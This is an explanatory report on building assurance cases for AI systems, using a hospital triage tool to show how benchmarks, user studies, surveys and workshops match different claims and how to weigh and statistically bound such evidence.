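# Matching evidence to claims in assurance arguments about AI: benchmarks, user studies, surveys and workshops

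## How an assurance case ties claims to evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some property, such as safety or fairness, in a stated context. A developer or operator writes one to show others, such as a regulator, a hospital board or the patients whom the system will affect, why they should believe a claim and where they might dispute it. It is usually a diagram, with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it, and test reports, survey results and other documents at the bottom. Tim Kelly, whose 1998 doctoral thesis the Alan Turing Institute's *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA* cites as influential, held that an assurance case needs both argument and evidence, because nobody is convinced by an unsupported argument and readers can't tell which goal unexplained evidence satisfies. Unexplained evidence is a familiar problem in engineering.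 The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference manual for one common way of drawing these arguments, describes projects that hand a certification authority a collection of safety reports with no coherent account of what they should demonstrate.

The method comes from safety engineering, where it is called the safety case. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since the 1950s, and the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, led to a formal requirement for them offshore. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), which reviews six industries, reports that a revised Ministry of Defence standard made them an essential part of defence procurement in 1996. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins), new defence, nuclear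 and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before approval. The regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that it has met the goal, which leaves more room for new technology than a list of prescribed technical requirements. However, Sujan and colleagues report criticism that some safety cases became tick-box exercises, and they found little evidence on how effective the approach is. More recently, researchers have applied the method to ethical goals. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) extends it to fairness and explainability, partly because earlier work on machine learning had treated even interpretability as something to assure only for the sake of safety. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the fairness of a clinical tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes are likely to develop hypertension.

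### The parts of a case

Both works belong to the research behind Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), a method and open-source platform. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed it with the University of York. A TEA case consists of a goal claim, a strategy, property claims, evidence and context. A hospital triage tool can illustrate these elements. The software sorts arriving patients by urgency, and its developer describes it as "explainable to users".

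That description is a goal claim, the broad claim at the top of the case, and it is too general to tie evidence to directly. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* uses nearly the same claim as its worked example and lists what it leaves open, including whether the users are experts or lay people, which techniques help them interpret an output, and whether they learn how uncertain that output is. Until the team settles these questions, two people can look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about the claim.

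A similar problem arose with COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica argued that it discriminated against black defendants because it wrongly labelled them high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that it was not biased, because a given score corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race. As Kaas and colleagues describe it, each side could cite a recognised statistical measure of fairness. The two measures support different claims, and calling the system "fair" does not specify which claim the argument needs.

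A strategy sets out how the team will break the goal claim into narrower ones. For explainability, the Alan Turing Institute suggests three: providing clear rationales for the system's design and behaviour, using interpretable models, and offering user-friendly documentation. Another team might divide the same goal by stakeholder group or by stage of development. A strategy makes no claim about the system, so under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's test, deleting every strategy from a diagram should leave the logic of the claims intact. Strategies help reviewers, who can spot a missing branch more easily when they know how the team meant to divide the goal. Thinking about strategies can also change the goal. In the Institute's example, the team first claims that the system's *outputs* are explainable, then widens the claim to the whole system after realising that users need more than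 a rationale for each result.

Property claims sit below the strategy and are specific enough for evidence to support them. The TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide* says that a property claim must be a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. "The model achieves greater than 95% accuracy on the validation dataset" meets this condition, but "The team takes explainability seriously" probably would not. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adds that each box in the diagram should hold exactly one claim. "Clinicians understand and like the explanations" is two claims, and a survey showing only that clinicians like the explanations can easily be mistaken for support of both.

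Evidence forms the bottom layer of an assurance case. The TEA Platform sorts it into technical evidence (test results, benchmarks), process evidence (audits, certifications), stakeholder evidence (surveys, interviews, workshop outputs) and evidence of compliance with standards. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guidance, the type of evidence a team needs depends on the claim. For a claim about users' attitudes towards a system, the team may need findings from a workshop or survey that explored those attitudes. For a claim that a model's performance exceeds some threshold, it needs evidence about the test, such as benchmark scores and the methodology behind them. Reviewers need the methodology because they can't tell from a score alone what the team tested or how it marked the answers. The Institute otherwise leaves most of the matter open, hoping that teams who publish their cases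 will gradually settle on shared standards of evidence.

An assurance case can support a claim with several pieces of evidence and use the same evidence for more than one claim. In the Institute's worked example, one property claim is that the model's features strike the best balance between predictive performance and face validity, meaning that they look sensible to the people who judge them. The evidence for this claim is a model card (a short document reporting how several versions of the model performed) and workshops in which users assessed the features. The workshops, together with design documentation, also support a second claim about how the interface presents uncertainty.

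Each item of evidence needs a warrant, the reason it supports its claim. *Argument-based assurance cases*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses arguments to supply warrants by connecting a property to the evidence for it. TEA links a property claim directly to its evidence, with no separate box for the warrant. The TEA Platform lets teams attach written justifications to claims and strategies but not to evidence. A team can write the warrant into the justification for the property claim, but it can also link a claim to a document without explaining why the document supports it.

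Finally, context limits a claim to the stated users, setting and system version. The TEA Platform compares this to aviation, where nobody can assure the safety of an aircraft without specifying who will fly it, where, and in what weather. Context can be as narrow as "clinicians who have completed the mandatory 2-day training programme", or a single software version, with reassessment after any major change. *Ethical Assurance* reproduces a template by Ward and Habli (2020) for claiming that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The team completes the claim by specifying the time, setting and audience.

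### Relation to other notations

TEA is a simplified relative of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. GSN calls every claim a "goal", at any level of the diagram, and calls a reference to an item of evidence a "solution". It also has separate symbols for assumptions and justifications. The newer TEA guidance treats both, along with context, as notes attached to claims and strategies. The Alan Turing Institute accepts that this makes its TEA diagrams less expressive, but hopes that more people will be able to read them.

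The other common notation is *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from the safety firm Adelard. In CAE, a claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, and an argument describes the approach that supports it, for example "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards". Unlike a GSN strategy, which connects claims to other claims, a CAE argument can connect a claim directly to its evidence, which makes it an obvious place to state the warrant. Adelard permits authors to leave the warrant out where the intended audience will understand the step without it.

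| TEA | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | Goal | Claim |
| Property claim | Goal beneath another goal | Sub-claim |
| Strategy | Strategy | Argument |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence |
| Context | Context | Explanatory text within the claim |

None of these notations guarantees that an argument is sound. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using GSN does not establish that what it documents is true. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC 15026-2, sets requirements for a case's structure and contents but not for the quality of those contents. A team could therefore meet the standard while using a satisfaction survey to support a claim about accuracy.

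### The triage tool as an assurance case

A case like the triage tool's relies mainly on four kinds of evidence. A benchmark measures a model's performance on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a user study, people use the system while researchers observe their performance, understanding or behaviour. In a survey, a number of people answer the same questions about their own attitudes, behaviour or experience. In a workshop, a small group of stakeholders discusses a system or works through exercises about it, and the organisers record the points they raise.

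In the Alan Turing Institute's first example, healthcare professionals use the tool to triage patients in a hospital. In that context, the goal claim "the tool is explainable to users" might break down as follows.

| Subject | Property claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tool assigns the correct urgency level in at least 90% of a fixed set of past cases | Benchmark scores, with the methodology |
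| Understanding | After reading an explanation, clinicians can identify the factors behind the urgency level | User study that tests comprehension |
| Decisions | Clinicians make fewer triage errors with the explanations than without them | User study that compares the two conditions |
| Attitudes | Most clinicians in the department find the explanations clear enough to use on a shift | Survey of those clinicians |
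| Patients' concerns | The explanations deal with what patients worry about when software helps to rank them | Workshops with patients, plus design documentation |

The accuracy claim is a threshold claim, which states that a measured quantity is above or below a given value. Because a tool can be accurate but completely opaque, a case about explainability needs to justify including this claim. A reasonable justification is that a clear explanation of a wrong urgency level could make a clinician more confident in the mistake.

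The claim about patients needs defending too, because in this context the users are clinicians, not patients. One of the Alan Turing Institute's sample property claims is that users receive training in how to explain the system's outputs, and in a hospital clinicians will often be explaining those outputs to patients. Kaas and colleagues complain that work on fairness usually looks only at the people who receive a prediction and neglects the clinicians who work with it. When a goal is worded around "users", the more likely mistake is to neglect the patients.

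If the hospital has run its survey but no user study, it cannot keep the understanding claim as it stands. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises looking for more evidence and, failing that, weakening the claim until the existing evidence covers it, then checking every claim further up the diagram that depended on the old wording. "Clinicians can identify the factors" would become "clinicians report that they can identify the factors", and the team would have to check whether "explainable" still follows. Collecting all the evidence in the table takes considerable work. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a case study on the British government's website, lists time and organisational capacity among the method's limitations, and allows for smaller cases in proportion to the project.

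### When the users are patients

The Alan Turing Institute's second example keeps the goal claim word for word but changes the context so that patients now use the system themselves, remotely, through a smartphone app. It leaves readers to work out the consequences, which affect every row of the table.

The benchmark would need new cases, because a test set drawn from hospital records contains what a nurse measured and wrote down, whereas the app has only what a patient at home, perhaps frightened or feverish, types into a phone. A 90% score on the first kind of input does not establish 90% on the second. The comprehension study needs lay participants, including people who read with difficulty, and should run on a phone with no staff in the room. It also has to count different errors, including some that nobody else is there to catch, because patients and clinicians make different decisions.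 A clinician decides whom to see first, with the patient in view and colleagues nearby, while a patient decides whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor in the morning or go back to bed.

The hospital could send the attitude survey to everyone on the department's staff list. There is no such list of people who might one day use the app, so a representative sample of them is harder to find. The workshops change less because patients already took part in them, but patients would now be discussing a tool they would use themselves and would probably raise different issues.

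One of the Institute's sample claims hardly applies to an app, because a hospital can train its staff to explain the system's outputs but cannot count on training everyone who downloads the app. The team would need to replace the claim with one about the wording on the screen, and test that wording on people who have had no training.

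## What makes a piece of evidence fit a claim

A hospital that cites a staff survey to show that clinicians understand its triage tool relies on an unstated assumption that people who say they understand something usually do. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), a study of everyday arguments, the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of link between evidence and claim a "warrant". In his best-known example, the evidence is that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Toulmin called the support for a warrant, here the nationality laws, its "backing". He also allowed for exceptions, such as Harry having two foreign parents.

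A warrant can fail even when the evidence is accurate. Even if every clinician answered the survey honestly, the conclusion may be false because people often overrate their own understanding. The backing for this warrant would be research comparing what clinicians say they understand with how they score on a test.

In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), John Rushby calls it unfortunate that Toulmin influenced some of the pioneers of assurance cases. In logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and Rushby objects that Toulmin gave up the separation between reasoning and subject matter. The objection is strongest for the steps where claims support other claims. Rushby agrees that logic is not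 enough to connect evidence to a claim. In his slides *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments* (2016), he treats that step as a question of knowledge about the world, in which people weigh the evidence.

### Kane's validation of test scores

Educational testing has a well-developed theory of the same step. Suppose a pupil answers 32 of 40 mathematics questions correctly. A school could treat the score as a record of what the pupil did on the test, which requires only correct marking. If it treats the score as an estimate of the pupil's algebra ability, the questions have to represent algebra fairly. To use the score for university admission, the school would also want to know how pupils with similar scores later did on the course.

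The measurement theorist Michael Kane built his "argument-based" approach to validation around such differences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that, on Kane's account, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself, so it can't be judged until someone has stated what the scores are for. Validation then has two parts. The interpretation or use argument sets out the inferences that lead from the score to the conclusion, and the validity argument evaluates them.

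Kane also holds that more ambitious claims need more evidence, a point that *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) applies to generative AI. A test record is enough to support the claim that the triage tool matched the correct urgency level in 92% of 1,000 past cases. A claim about next year's patients also needs evidence that they will resemble the past cases. A claim that the tool makes the department safer needs evidence about what clinicians do with its output and what then happens to patients. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* warns that a result can turn into a larger claim after publication, as papers and online platforms repeat it without its original limits.

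Kane describes the inferences as a chain, in which strong evidence for one link cannot make up for weakness in another. The hospital could test the tool on 100,000 past cases and learn nothing more about whether clinicians use it well. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds a difficulty that is common in AI, where different organisations produce evidence in separate studies and someone combines it later. A vendor's benchmark and a hospital's user study may both be sound, but they cannot be combined in one argument if they cover different versions of the tool.

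### What the team measured and what it concludes

Assurance 2.0 makes this inference a separate step in the diagram. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) as a stricter form of assurance case that builds on the CAE and GSN notations. Each item of evidence first supports a "measured claim", which describes what the evidence is. A second step leads to a "useful claim", which states what the evidence means, according to their summary *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024). *Ethical Assurance* has a comparable layer, the "evidential claim", which describes the evidence in a sentence before the case refers to the document itself.

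Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example comes from software testing. The measured claim is that the tests exercised the program to a specified level of coverage, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that a fault might activate. A written justification connects the two, often by citing an established theory of testing. A "side-claim" records any conditions on which the justification depends. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) suggest in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the side-claim in this example might require engineers to measure coverage on the code the machine executes, which can differ from the source code.

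In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby show what can go wrong when what was measured isn't separated from the useful claim. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But these figures measured damage, while the useful claim was about survival, and they came entirely from planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald inferred that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised putting armour where the returning planes had no holes.

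For the triage tool, the measured claim might be that its urgency level matched a senior nurse's in 920 of 1,000 past cases. The useful claim is that it assigns the correct level to at least 90% of arriving patients. To infer the second from the first, the team has to assume that the nurse was right, that the hospital is running the tested version, that clinicians on a busy shift enter as much information as the old records contain, and that the old cases resemble the new ones. If the hospital left incomplete records out of the test set, it may have repeated the mistake Wald caught, because the sickest patients may be the ones whose forms nobody had time to fill in.

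### Four questions for any pairing

These examples suggest four questions to ask about any claim and the evidence offered for it.

1. Is the evidence about the same object?
2. Does it measure the same quantity?
3. Does it come from the same people and conditions?
4. Is it strong enough?

Evidence should be about the same object as the claim. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a white shoe appears to confirm it. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this paradox with the philosopher Jean Nicod's rule that only evidence about ravens should count. In assurance, the usual mistake is to rely on evidence about an earlier version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether a program's output is correct, that a team had validated on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have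 since changed, the validation provides no information about the oracle's judgements on the changed requirements. AI products are especially exposed to this problem because a supplier may update the underlying model without the hospital's knowledge.

The survey of clinicians fails as evidence of understanding because it measures a different quantity, their opinion of their own understanding. If a hospital tests explanations on doctors and then makes a claim about patients at home, the people and conditions don't match. If the evidence and the claim differ in any of these ways, collecting more of the same evidence will not help. The team needs different evidence, a narrower claim or a good reason why the difference doesn't matter. The Alan Turing Institute's *Technique Evaluation* applies a similar test to methods considered for the institute's database of assurance techniques. It asks what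 kind of output each method produces and whether that output can be credible evidence for specific claims.

The table applies the first three questions to six types of claim. "Yes" means the evidence can support the claim directly if the team collects it well.

| Claim | Benchmark | User study | Survey | Workshop | Records and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attitude:** most clinicians find the explanations clear enough to use | No: tests the tool, not people's views | Weak: shows behaviour, not opinion | Yes, if respondents represent the department | Shows which views exist, not how common they are | No |
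| **Understanding:** clinicians can identify the factors behind an urgency level | No: tests the tool, not the clinicians | Yes, if it tests comprehension | Weak: measures belief about understanding | Can uncover misunderstandings, not count them | Weak: training logs show attendance |
| **Outcome:** clinicians make fewer triage errors with the explanations | No: leaves the clinicians out | Yes, if it compares both conditions | Weak: measures opinion about errors | Can suggest causes of error | Partial: error logs, if little else changed |
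| **Threshold:** the tool is correct in at least 90% of a fixed set of past cases | Yes, with the methodology | No: mixes in clinicians' decisions | No: measures opinion | No | Can confirm how the team ran the test |
| **Comparison:** the new version is no less accurate than the old one | Yes, if both take the same test | Only for the accuracy of clinicians using each version | Weak: measures preference | No | Partial: logs, if the patients were similar |
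| **Process:** the team consulted patients before fixing the design | No | No | Weak: relies on memory | Yes: a dated record of the session | Yes |

A claim can belong to more than one row. "At least 80% of clinicians find the explanations clear" is both a threshold claim and a claim about an attitude, so it needs a survey large enough to distinguish 80% from 75%. The process row is easy to misuse, because a record that the team consulted patients does not show that the design addresses their concerns.

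### Lee and colleagues' taxonomy

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI safety cases, and added seven by hand when they mapped the literature. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* presents their larger classification, which distinguishes three types of claim. For the triage tool, an assertion-based claim would be that it is safe for sorting patients, or at least as safe as the previous version. A constraint-based claim would limit this to certain conditions, such as adult patients and trained staff. A capability-based claim would rest on the tool being unable to do something, such as discharge a patient. A team can use these types together with the rows above, because the types describe how a claim frames safety and the rows describe what to measure.

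The review sorts evidence into seven families and gives most of them their own quality focus.

| Evidence family | Examples | Quality focus |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Stress tests, deliberate attacks on the system, user studies | Representative data, reproducible procedures, coverage of operating contexts |
| Comparative benchmarking | Scores against people or older systems | Fair comparators, equivalent scope, statistical significance |
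| Model-based risk analysis | Probability models, simulations | Transparent assumptions, calibration with real data, sensitivity analysis |
| Expert-derived | Structured expert reviews, scenario exercises, forecasts | Diverse expertise, transparent reasoning, explicit uncertainty |
| Formal verification | Mathematical proofs that a property holds | Sound proofs, a match between the verified model and the real system |
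| Operational and field data | Logs, performance reports, audit trails | Recency, authenticity, traceability to system versions |
| Mechanistic | Analysis of a model's internal workings | The general criteria below |

Lee and colleagues also list five general criteria: independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. Recency helps show whether the evidence is about the right object, because old results may come from an old version. Coverage and representativeness concern people and conditions, while independence and reproducibility affect strength. None of the five covers whether the evidence measures the quantity in the claim, which for benchmarks is the problem of construct validity. A survey of clinicians' confidence can meet all five and still be poor evidence of their understanding. The paper also has no separate family of evidence for attitude surveys or stakeholder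 workshops, perhaps because the literature it reviews is mainly about safety.

Lee and colleagues intend the categories as different ways of looking at one argument, so the same item can appear under several headings. They list formal verification both as its own family and as a kind of mechanistic evidence. A benchmark score can be an empirical test result when the claim is that accuracy exceeds 90%, and comparative evidence when the claim is that one version beats another. This is consistent with Kane's view, since what has to be true of the score depends on how it is used. The overlap makes the counts in each category hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues also assigned some studies to categories that the studies' own authors had not used, and they acknowledge that this leaves room for bias.

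Lee and colleagues' criticisms of existing practice are more useful than their counts. Claims that a system is "no worse than" a baseline are often made without explaining whether the baseline itself is safe. Many cases include test results without establishing how independent, recent or reproducible they are, and at most a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring after deployment. Lee and colleagues try their own scheme on a government system for evaluating tenders.

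### How far evidence should move a belief

Strength depends on a comparison that is easy to forget. Evidence can agree with a claim and be almost worthless, because it would have looked much the same if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One way to express this is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if C is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds on the claim:

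odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The logarithm of this ratio is a measure of weight of evidence, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for wartime codebreaking. Rushby prefers to start from these probabilities because people find it easier to judge how likely an observation is given a claim than how likely the claim is given the observation.

Suppose the claim is that users understand the triage tool's display, and the team initially gives it a 0.5 probability of being true. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

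| Result | Probability if users understand | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users say they understand | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| Most users do not say so | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Users pass a comprehension test | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.89 |
| Users fail the test | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

If users do understand, a favourable survey is slightly more likely than a passed test, but it is far weaker evidence because most users would probably say they understood even if they didn't. An unfavourable survey is more informative, and under these assumptions it halves the probability of the claim. A team could therefore reasonably use a cheap survey to find a bad display early, but would still need the test to show that a display is good.

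A high final probability can come from what the team already believed rather than from strong evidence. If the team had started at 0.9, the favourable survey would have raised the probability only to about 0.92. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore look at how much the evidence changes the probability.

Repeating a survey adds less support than the number of surveys suggests. Nine independent surveys, each with a ratio of 1.29, would together slightly outweigh one passed test, but nine surveys of the same clinicians are not independent, because whatever makes people overrate their understanding in one will affect the others. Bloomfield and Rushby's general rule, derived from the probability formulas, is that the most valuable second piece of evidence would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising given both the first piece and the claim. After a run of successful tests, another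 success would be unsurprising anyway, so a different method, such as analysing the code without running it, would add more.

The numbers are judgements, and different judgements would change the results. If only half of users who don't understand would say that they do, the survey brings the team's confidence to 0.64 instead of 0.56. If 30% of groups who don't understand would pass the test by luck or good guessing, the test brings it to 0.74. The test remains the better evidence in both cases, and that ranking is more dependable than any individual figure. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend numerical values in most cases, and think that informal grades such as "low" and "high" already help.

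*Ethical Assurance* notes that how much evidence is enough depends partly on the audience, because a reviewer who trusts the developer may accept a plain statement where an external auditor would demand documents. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, points out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for sufficient weight.

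### Whether a whole case can have a number

Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the claim at the top of the diagram. An assessor gives each piece of evidence a number, and a formula combines the numbers step by step up to that claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway (2016), examines twelve such techniques for NASA. Graydon and Holloway found that proponents usually offered one worked example with a plausible result, which cannot show that a technique is reliable. The two researchers therefore altered the examples to see whether the results stayed plausible.

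They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. Rushby's slides and his later paper with Bloomfield report that all twelve failed, but two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one. In one technique, cutting confidence in the completeness of a list of hazards from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from about 90% to 86%. Techniques that average their inputs can also produce higher confidence without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two claims held at 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

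Graydon and Holloway found empirical support for only two techniques. For one, 31 master's students assessed sample arguments in an experiment, and the technique's results differed from theirs by about as much as the students' own results varied when they repeated an assessment. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same data to set the technique's parameters and to test it. Support for the other technique came from a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and 8 neither agreed nor disagreed. The respondents had no data on its accuracy, so their opinions were poor evidence of it. In the terms of the table of claims, the proponents had used an attitude survey to support an outcome claim.

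Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the failed techniques combine checking whether an argument is sound with measuring how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check the logic and look for objections, and calculate confidence only if the argument passes. A hazard list with 0.01% confidence would stop the process before that calculation. They also dismiss the split-claim example as contrived, because ten fragments of a test campaign would each deserve less confidence than the whole.

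Bloomfield and Rushby have changed how they calculate confidence in a claim. They used to multiply the confidence in each supporting claim, or add up the doubts, but they no longer recommend either for general use because the results for the top-level claim were always very low. For example, multiplying the confidence in ten independent claims at 95% each gives about 60%. Their new method uses different formulas depending on whether the supporting claims cover separate parts of a problem or approach the same part in different ways. In the second case, confidence can rise instead of falling.

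Bloomfield and Rushby argue for using numbers partly because aviation and other industries require less assurance for less critical components, and a number helps a team judge what it loses by doing less work. Words can also mislead, as when decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. But Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on quantitative estimates that understated the risk while engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

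The 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. The paper also describes a compromise that records how many identified objections a team has resolved, with "5|7" meaning five out of seven. This is simple to audit, but it gives a trivial objection the same weight as a fatal one, and a team can improve its score by looking less hard for objections.

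Bloomfield and Rushby also regard the calculation as a supplement to logical review, so the two sides disagree less than it appears. Graydon and Holloway still have the stronger position on using such numbers to approve a system, because a method that handles their counterexamples may still give inaccurate figures. They want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on such a method. Likelihood ratios for a single step are easier to defend, because a team can use them to choose between a survey and a test without trusting the exact values.

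Calculation can also hide a mismatch between evidence and claim. The case in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes the claim that monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". The supporting evidence concerns both the ability to detect attacks and the speed of detection, and there is doubt about the speed. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's procedure, an assessor sets that doubt aside and weighs the remaining evidence. The resulting weight could be strong, but it would reflect only the ability to detect attacks, and the claim is also about speed. If the team cannot resolve a significant doubt about speed, the case fails to establish its top claim, however strong the rest of the evidence is.

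## Benchmark scores as evidence that a system passes a threshold

The claim "The tool ranks at least 90% of cases correctly" doesn't specify which cases, which version of the tool, or how sure the hospital wants to be. A team that settles these points after seeing the results can often find a reading under which the tool passes. Preregistration, which means writing the plan down before collecting any data, prevents this. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), recommends it for tests of AI models. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union and Britain.

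For the triage tool, the full claim might look like this.

| Part of the claim | Triage tool |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of cases in which the tool's urgency level matches the level that two senior nurses agreed on |
| Value | At least 90% |
| Task population | Adults arriving at this hospital's emergency department, with the test cases drawn at random from its records |
| System version | Version 3.2, with the settings the hospital will use |
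| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided |
| Decision rule | Accept the claim if the lower confidence bound is at least 90%, with one test per version |

Allowing only one test makes it less likely that a tool passes by luck. A tool whose true accuracy is exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the team may take the test up to five times, with fresh cases each time, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 23%.

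Whether the team needs statistics of this kind depends on the task population. *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's introduction to its publication AI 800-3 (February 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider range of similar questions. If the hospital's claim covers only a fixed set of 200 past cases, 184 correct answers are enough to settle it, except that the tool might answer differently on another run. If the claim covers future patients, those 200 cases are a sample. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, so the team has to choose which accuracy it means before comparing models. Whether the sampled records represent real triage work is a separate question of validity.

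### Two tests with the same score

Suppose one hospital tests the tool on 200 cases and it gets 184 right, while another tests it on 1,000 and it gets 920 right. Both scores are 92%. To find out whether either supports a claim of at least 90%, the team can calculate a lower confidence bound with the formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

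Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided confidence level of 95%.

| Result | Score | Lower bound | Claim of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 of 200 | 92% | 0.883 | Not supported |
| 920 of 1,000 | 92% | 0.905 | Supported |

The smaller test is inconclusive about whether the tool reaches 90%, because a tool with a true accuracy of 89% could easily get 184 right. To pass, the tool would have needed at least 187 correct answers out of 200, or 916 out of 1,000. The result also depends on the confidence level. At 99%, the lower bound for the larger test drops to 0.898, so that test no longer supports the claim.

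A team can use a power analysis to calculate a tool's chance of passing a test before deciding whether to run it. If the tool's true accuracy is 92%, it has about a 26% chance of passing the 200-case test and about a 70% chance of passing the larger one. Both NAAIMES and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommend this calculation. A hospital that can test only 200 cases might do better to claim 85%.

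Miller uses a simpler formula, which subtracts z√(p(1 − p)/n) from the score. For the two triage tests it gives 0.888 and 0.906, which lead to the same verdicts. The simple formula is less reliable for small tests and for scores near 100%. If a tool answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly, it gives a lower bound of 100%, while Wilson's gives 88%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian equivalent for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Another common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the observed answers, and it can do worse. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated yes/no tests with 15 to 100 questions and found that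 the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value about 83% of the time, against 95% for Wilson's.

### When the cases are not independent

These calculations assume that every case is an independent draw. Suppose the 1,000 cases came from 100 shifts, ten from each. Cases from one shift resemble each other, perhaps because the same nurse wrote the notes or the same virus filled the waiting room, so the tenth case adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI testing:

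design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. With ten cases per shift and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 1,000 cases then carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. The tool still scores 92%, but the lower bound falls to 0.898, so the larger test no longer supports the claim.

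Clustering can greatly reduce the effective number of questions in a test. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error that accounts for clustering was 3.05 times the one that ignores it. That leaves the equivalent of roughly 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was only 1.10 for another reading test, RACE-H, so a team has to measure the effect on its own data. The correction also needs many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered version of the simple standard error formula was still inaccurate on small tests.

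Running the same 200 cases five times is an extreme form of clustering, because the 1,000 answers come from only 200 cases. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each case first, then calculating the standard error across cases. Repeats reduce the noise between runs, but they can't make up for having few cases. In Miller's worked example, no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds of the variance.

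### Rare failures

A tool can be 92% accurate and still send a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue. A hospital would want a separate claim that sets a much lower limit on errors of that kind, and would hope to see none during the test.

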